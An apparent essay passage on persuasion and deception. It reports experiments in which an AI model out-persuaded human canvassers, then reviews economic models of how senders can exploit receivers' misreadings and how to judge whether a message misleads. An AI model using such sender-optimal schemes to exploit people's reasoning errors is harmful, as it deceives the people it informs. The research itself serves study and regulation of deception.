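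In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Because this experiment measured donations instead of opinions, it is harder to dismiss the earlier results as people telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear, although each participant had only £1 at stake.

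Most of the effect was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Did people update wrongly?

A shift of 12.9 points can't show by itself that anyone was manipulated or made a mistake. Two participants could both move from 40 to 53, the first after hearing accurate facts that should have taken her to 70, and the second after hearing invented statistics that should not have moved her at all. Both would count as 13-point shifts in the average, even though the first moved too little. Even a complete change of mind can be correct, as when the customer hears what her fund's fee will cost her over 30 years.

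Nobody can calculate the right answer to a question such as whether the government should raise a tax, as they can in an urn experiment. How much a participant agrees depends partly on her values, which can't be correct or incorrect, and partly on her beliefs about many separate facts. Her partner's claims are evidence about some of those facts, but nobody has measured how strong that evidence is.

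In the 2025 experiments, people moved on average towards whichever position the model defended, even though the 707 issues were politically balanced. This looks suspicious because a Bayesian's posteriors average to her prior, so if she knows that her partner is an advocate, her average movement over many issues should be zero. But this applies to probabilities, and the participants rated their agreement. They also may not have expected an advocate, in which case they were wrong about the sender but could still have updated correctly given what they believed about him.

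The findings on accuracy are more worrying, though they don't settle the question either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that he had lied or made things up. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants evidently couldn't tell them apart. A Bayesian with the same difficulty would also treat them alike, but she would discount all of them according to how often such claims are false. The experiments didn't measure whether participants discounted them enough.

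It is also unclear why the effect faded. A Bayesian with a perfect memory who learned nothing further would have kept her new opinion. People may have forgotten the arguments during those months, or they may have heard good replies to them.

To find mistakes in updating, researchers would need to give the persuader a factual question with a known answer, limit him to evidence of known strength, and ask participants for a probability before and after they hear him, as experimenters have long done with coloured balls.

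## Can a message be called misleading when nobody knows how the receiver will read it?

Suppose a reviewer knows that a fund deserves 7 out of 10. Some of his readers take ratings literally, while others think that reviewers are too generous and subtract one. If he says "7", the literal readers correctly believe 7 and the others believe 6. If he says "8", the literal readers believe 8 and the others correctly believe 7.

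Under Sobel's test, a message is deceptive if another message would have left the reader closer to the truth. By this test, "7" deceives the second group, "8" deceives the first, and any other rating deceives both. "7 or 8" also deceives both, because each reader gives the truth a probability of only half, when a single number would have made her certain of it. Sobel's guarantee that a sender can always avoid deception applies only when there is a single way of reading the messages.

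The difficulty remains if there is only one reader and the reviewer doesn't know which kind she is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she reads literally. Averaged over the two possibilities, the probability she gives to a quality of 7 is 0.9 after "7" and only 0.1 after "8". Yet Sobel's main definition doesn't count even "8" as deceptive for this averaged reader, because she gives a quality of 6 no probability after "8" but some after "7". The averages don't show that each rating would mislead one of the two kinds of reader.

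A test result that both kinds of reader understand would solve the problem, since both would then believe 7. Without one, the sender may be unable to avoid misleading someone. Sobel describes a 2003 model by Vincent Crawford in which a player announces which of two moves he will make. Some listeners believe him and others expect the opposite, so either announcement misleads one group.

### Receivers with different priors

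Most theoretical work on unfamiliar receivers is about what the sender should do. In the simplest case, the sender knows the receiver's prior, and it differs from his own. Suppose a customer invests a share of her savings equal to her probability that a fund is good, and her adviser wants that share to be as high as possible. If both have a prior of 0.3, he expects no gain on average from any study, because her posteriors average to 0.3. But if his prior is 0.6 and hers is still 0.3, he expects a fully revealing study to raise her share to 0.6 on average. She expects it to leave her share at 0.3 on average, so she has no reason to object.

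With only two states, the sender gains from a difference in priors only if he is more optimistic than the receiver. With three or more states, Alonso and Câmara show that persuasion benefits him for almost every pair of priors when the receiver's action depends only on her expectation of some quantity, even if he would gain nothing under a shared prior.

Differing priors also make it harder to say who has been misled. Suppose a partial study doubles the odds that the fund is good. The adviser is now 75% sure and the customer 46% sure, and both have used Bayes' rule correctly. Anyone who calls her belief too low has to justify using the adviser's prior instead of hers. Sobel judges a message by what the sender expects it to do. We can use that test to determine whether the adviser meant to deceive her, but not whether he succeeded.

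The sender may not know the receiver's prior, a case that *Persuading skeptics and reaffirming believers* (Alonso and Câmara, 2014) also considers. Suppose the prosecutor knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, but knows only that the judge's prior is at least 20%. To be sure of convincing her, he needs evidence four times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. He can therefore incriminate only a quarter of the innocent, and he gets about 47 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60. The judge decides correctly in about 82 cases instead of 70.

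### Planning for the worst mistake

A sender may also know the receiver's prior but not how accurately she will update it. De Clippel and Zhang consider a sender who assumes only that the receiver's belief will fall within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the correct posterior. For each correct posterior, he calculates his payoff from the belief in that range that is worst for him, then draws the smallest concave curve that lies on or above the graph of these payoffs.

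For the prosecutor, this raises the target belief from 0.5 to $0.5+\varepsilon$. If the judge's belief may be off by 0.1, he aims for 0.6, incriminates 20 innocent defendants instead of 30, and gets 50 convictions. She is then right in 80 cases out of 100 whether or not she makes such a mistake, whereas under his original scheme the slightest underestimate would have made her acquit everyone.

The same caution can leave a receiver knowing less. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot and Langbort, 2024) studies senders who care how far the receiver's estimate is from some target. As a simple numerical example of the model, suppose a company's profits differ from forecasts by $x$ standard deviations, where $x$ follows a bell curve. The manager wants investors to react mildly, so his loss is the squared distance between their estimate and $0.6x$. If the investors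 are Bayesian, his loss is $0.16x^2$ when he announces a surprise and $0.36x^2$ when he hides it, so he announces every surprise.

Now suppose their estimate may be off by up to 0.5 in either direction, and he plans for the worst. The cost of announcing a surprise becomes

$$(0.4|x|+0.5)^2 = 0.16x^2+0.4|x|+0.25.$$

If he hides good and bad surprises of the same size, investors who hear nothing should estimate zero. Allowing for the worst error, his average loss from silence is then $0.36x^2+0.25$, so he announces only surprises larger than two standard deviations, or about one in 22. Even if the investors make no mistakes, their mean squared error rises from zero to 74% of what it would be with no announcements.

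Massicot and Langbort find a similar pattern when the sender's information has many dimensions. Exact solutions are difficult, so they use an approximation that keeps the sender's loss to at most twice the minimum. Under this approximation, the sender reveals the same number of dimensions or fewer as the possible mistakes grow.

So the judge gains from the sender's caution and the investors lose from it. Both can happen because the method protects the sender's payoff and affects the receiver's beliefs only as a side effect. A fund reviewer who wanted to protect readers could instead keep the largest error as small as possible by saying "7.5", which leaves every reader wrong by half a point, whereas "7" or "8" leaves one group wrong by a full point. Yet "7.5" is false, and it deceives both groups by Sobel's test. Even a sender who cares about the receivers has to choose between making some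 of them exactly right and making none of them very wrong.

### A receiver who misses connections

In *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025), the receiver knows how common each of two facts is but treats them as unrelated. A company wants to continue projects that are profitable, and it hires a consultant who cares only about whether they are sustainable. She knows about the company's mistake and chooses her recommendations accordingly. The first column of figures below comes from their example, and the second is a variation with the same totals:

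| Type of project | Number per 100 | Number in the variation | What the company assumes in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable and profitable | 15 | 5 | 10.5 |
| Sustainable but loss-making | 20 | 30 | 24.5 |
| Unsustainable but profitable | 15 | 25 | 19.5 |
| Unsustainable and loss-making | 50 | 40 | 45.5 |

In the original example, a company that understood the connection would follow a recommendation to continue all 35 sustainable projects and five of the unsustainable but profitable ones. Half of those 40 projects make money, so the company is only just willing to follow the advice. It makes the right choice for 70 of the 100 projects, the same number as if it terminated them all. The naive company needs more convincing, so the consultant recommends continuing about 11 of the unsustainable but profitable projects instead of five. The company then makes the right choice for about 76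 projects, and the consultant gets the outcome she wants for 89 instead of 95.

In the variation, the mistake hurts the company. The consultant does best by recommending the five projects that are both sustainable and profitable, along with 13 that are sustainable but loss-making. The company thinks half of the recommended projects are profitable, when only 28% are. It is right 62 times, less often than if it had taken no advice.

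Senkov and Kerman prove that the mistake helps the receiver exactly when it makes cases where both sides want the same thing seem rarer than they are. The company assumes there are 56 such cases, but there are 65 in the original example and 45 in the variation. A regulator who knew only that companies make this mistake couldn't tell whether the consultant was taking advantage of it.

### Predicting choices is easier than finding beliefs

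Another approach is to fit a model of the receiver to data. Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, allow for two departures from the ideal. The receiver's belief $D$ lies between the correct posterior $\mu$ and some fixed reference belief $\mu^*$, and her choice is partly random:

$$D=\gamma\mu^*+(1-\gamma)\mu, \qquad \Pr(\text{choose X})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2D-1)}}.$$

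A larger $\gamma$ means a more distorted belief, and a larger $\beta$ means a more consistent choice.

Tang and Ho tested the model on 400 online workers, who each answered 20 questions. In each question, a worker saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, X and Y, and earned three cents for correctly guessing which urn it came from. The prior probability of X was 20% for about half of the workers and 40% for the rest. Tang and Ho chose the urns' contents so that the posterior probability of X after a red ball took the same eight values, from 0.2 to 0.9, in both groups. Bayesian workers in both groups would have guessed Y when the posterior was below 0.5 and X when it was above. The two groups instead behaved differently, and in each group the share choosing X rose gradually with the posterior.

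On data held back from the fitting, the model's squared error was 0.051 in the first group and 0.042 in the second, while a model of Bayesian workers had an error of 0.123 in both. Both models allowed for some workers who guessed at random. The fitted model also came much closer than the Bayesian model to predicting which scheme would serve a sender best. In the group with the 40% prior, the best scheme for the sender raised the correct posterior to between 0.6 and 0.7, though a Bayesian would need only 0.5.

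The experiment used a narrow set of questions, and in nearly all of them urn X held only red balls. Tang and Ho also recorded choices and not beliefs, which is a more serious limitation for judging deception because very different beliefs can produce the same choices. Suppose the correct posterior is 0.9. One worker believes 0.9 but chooses rather carelessly ($\gamma=0$, $\beta=2$). Another moves halfway from the correct posterior to 0.5, so she believes 0.7, but she chooses more consistently ($\gamma=0.5$, $\mu^*=0.5$, $\beta=4$). Both choose X 83% of the time, and their choices match at every other posterior too. The difference between the two groups suggests some distortion, but we can't tell how much from the formula. This problem matters to anyone trying to work out what the buyers believed, though a seller who only wants to predict sales can ignore it.

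Tang and Ho point out that almost all research on persuasion, including their own, is aimed at finding the scheme that is best for the sender. They warn that this could harm the public when senders such as companies and governments have different interests from the people they inform. A better model of how people respond would make such a sender more effective.

### Whose reading should count?

Anyone who wants to call a message misleading has to choose a reader to judge it by. There are four obvious candidates:

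| Reader | What one has to measure | What this standard gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The actual person | Her beliefs after this message and after the alternatives | Blames the sender for misreadings he couldn't have foreseen |
| An ideal Bayesian with her prior | Her prior, and how often the sender sends each message in each state | Misses deception that exploits her errors in reasoning |
| A literal reader | What the words mean, and a prior if they are vague | Misses true statements that invite false conclusions |
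| A reasonable consumer | Which readings are reasonable, and how common each one is | Excuses a sender who exploits an unusual reader |

The actual person is the right choice for measuring harm, but she hears only one message, so nobody can observe what she would have believed after a different one. Researchers can give different messages to similar people and compare their average beliefs, but averages can hide opposite errors, as they did with the two kinds of reader of the fund review.

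The ideal Bayesian reader is useful for finding out how much a sender's messages reveal. Giving this reader the person's own prior allows for honest disagreement, but it also means accepting her mistakes about the world. The naive company in Senkov and Kerman's model applies Bayes' rule perfectly to a wrong prior. By this standard, the company is right to believe that half of the recommended projects are profitable, even in the variation, where only 28% are. Giving the ideal reader the correct prior would expose the error, but someone would have to know what that prior is.

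Judging a message by how a literal reader would take it requires the least evidence. But she believes every lie, so this standard amounts to little more than checking whether the sender's words are true. The reviewer's "8" would count as misleading even if all his readers subtracted one.

US deception law judges a message by how a reasonable consumer would read it. That consumer could be credulous, fully rational or, as Sobel adds, a mixture of the two. If both readings of the fund review are reasonable, the verdict depends on how many people a message has to mislead to count as deceptive. If misleading one group is enough, every rating breaks the rule. If it takes a majority and 60% of readers are literal, "7" is acceptable and "8" isn't.

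The reasonable consumer seems the best of the four standards for a rule that applies to everyone who publishes ratings, because a publisher can find out in advance how people usually read ratings. It is a poor standard for a private conversation. If a salesman knows that a customer adds two points to every rating, he can say "7" to make her believe 9, and he shouldn't be able to defend himself by pointing out that other people would have understood him correctly.

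### What nobody needs a reader to judge

If the reviewer's scale has an accepted meaning, "8" is false for a fund that deserves 7, whoever reads it. Statements about probabilities are harder to judge. Sobel imagines a weather forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 95% but announces 5%. Sobel would like to call this a lie, but an observer may not be able to prove what the forecaster knew. A long record would help, because if it rains on most of the days for which she announces 5%, her forecasts are wrong even if nobody listens to them.

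Whether a sender withheld evidence depends on what he had and what he showed. An investigator can check this from the sender's files or a public register, without knowing anything about the audience. A company that hides a failed drug trial has withheld evidence even from a doctor who never reads trial reports, although by Sobel's definition it hasn't deceived that doctor.

These two checks are the firmest basis for a rule, but they don't show what anyone came to believe. To go further without settling on a single reader, one could list plausible readers and object to a message only if another message would have brought at least one of them closer to the truth and taken none of them further away. In the review, "9" fails this test because "8" would have brought both kinds of reader closer to the truth, and "6" fails because "7" would have done the same. Both "7" and "8" pass, unless the reviewer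 had a test result that everyone would have understood. The verdicts still depend on which readers are listed. If the list also includes readers who subtract two, "9" passes, because those readers would take it to mean 7.
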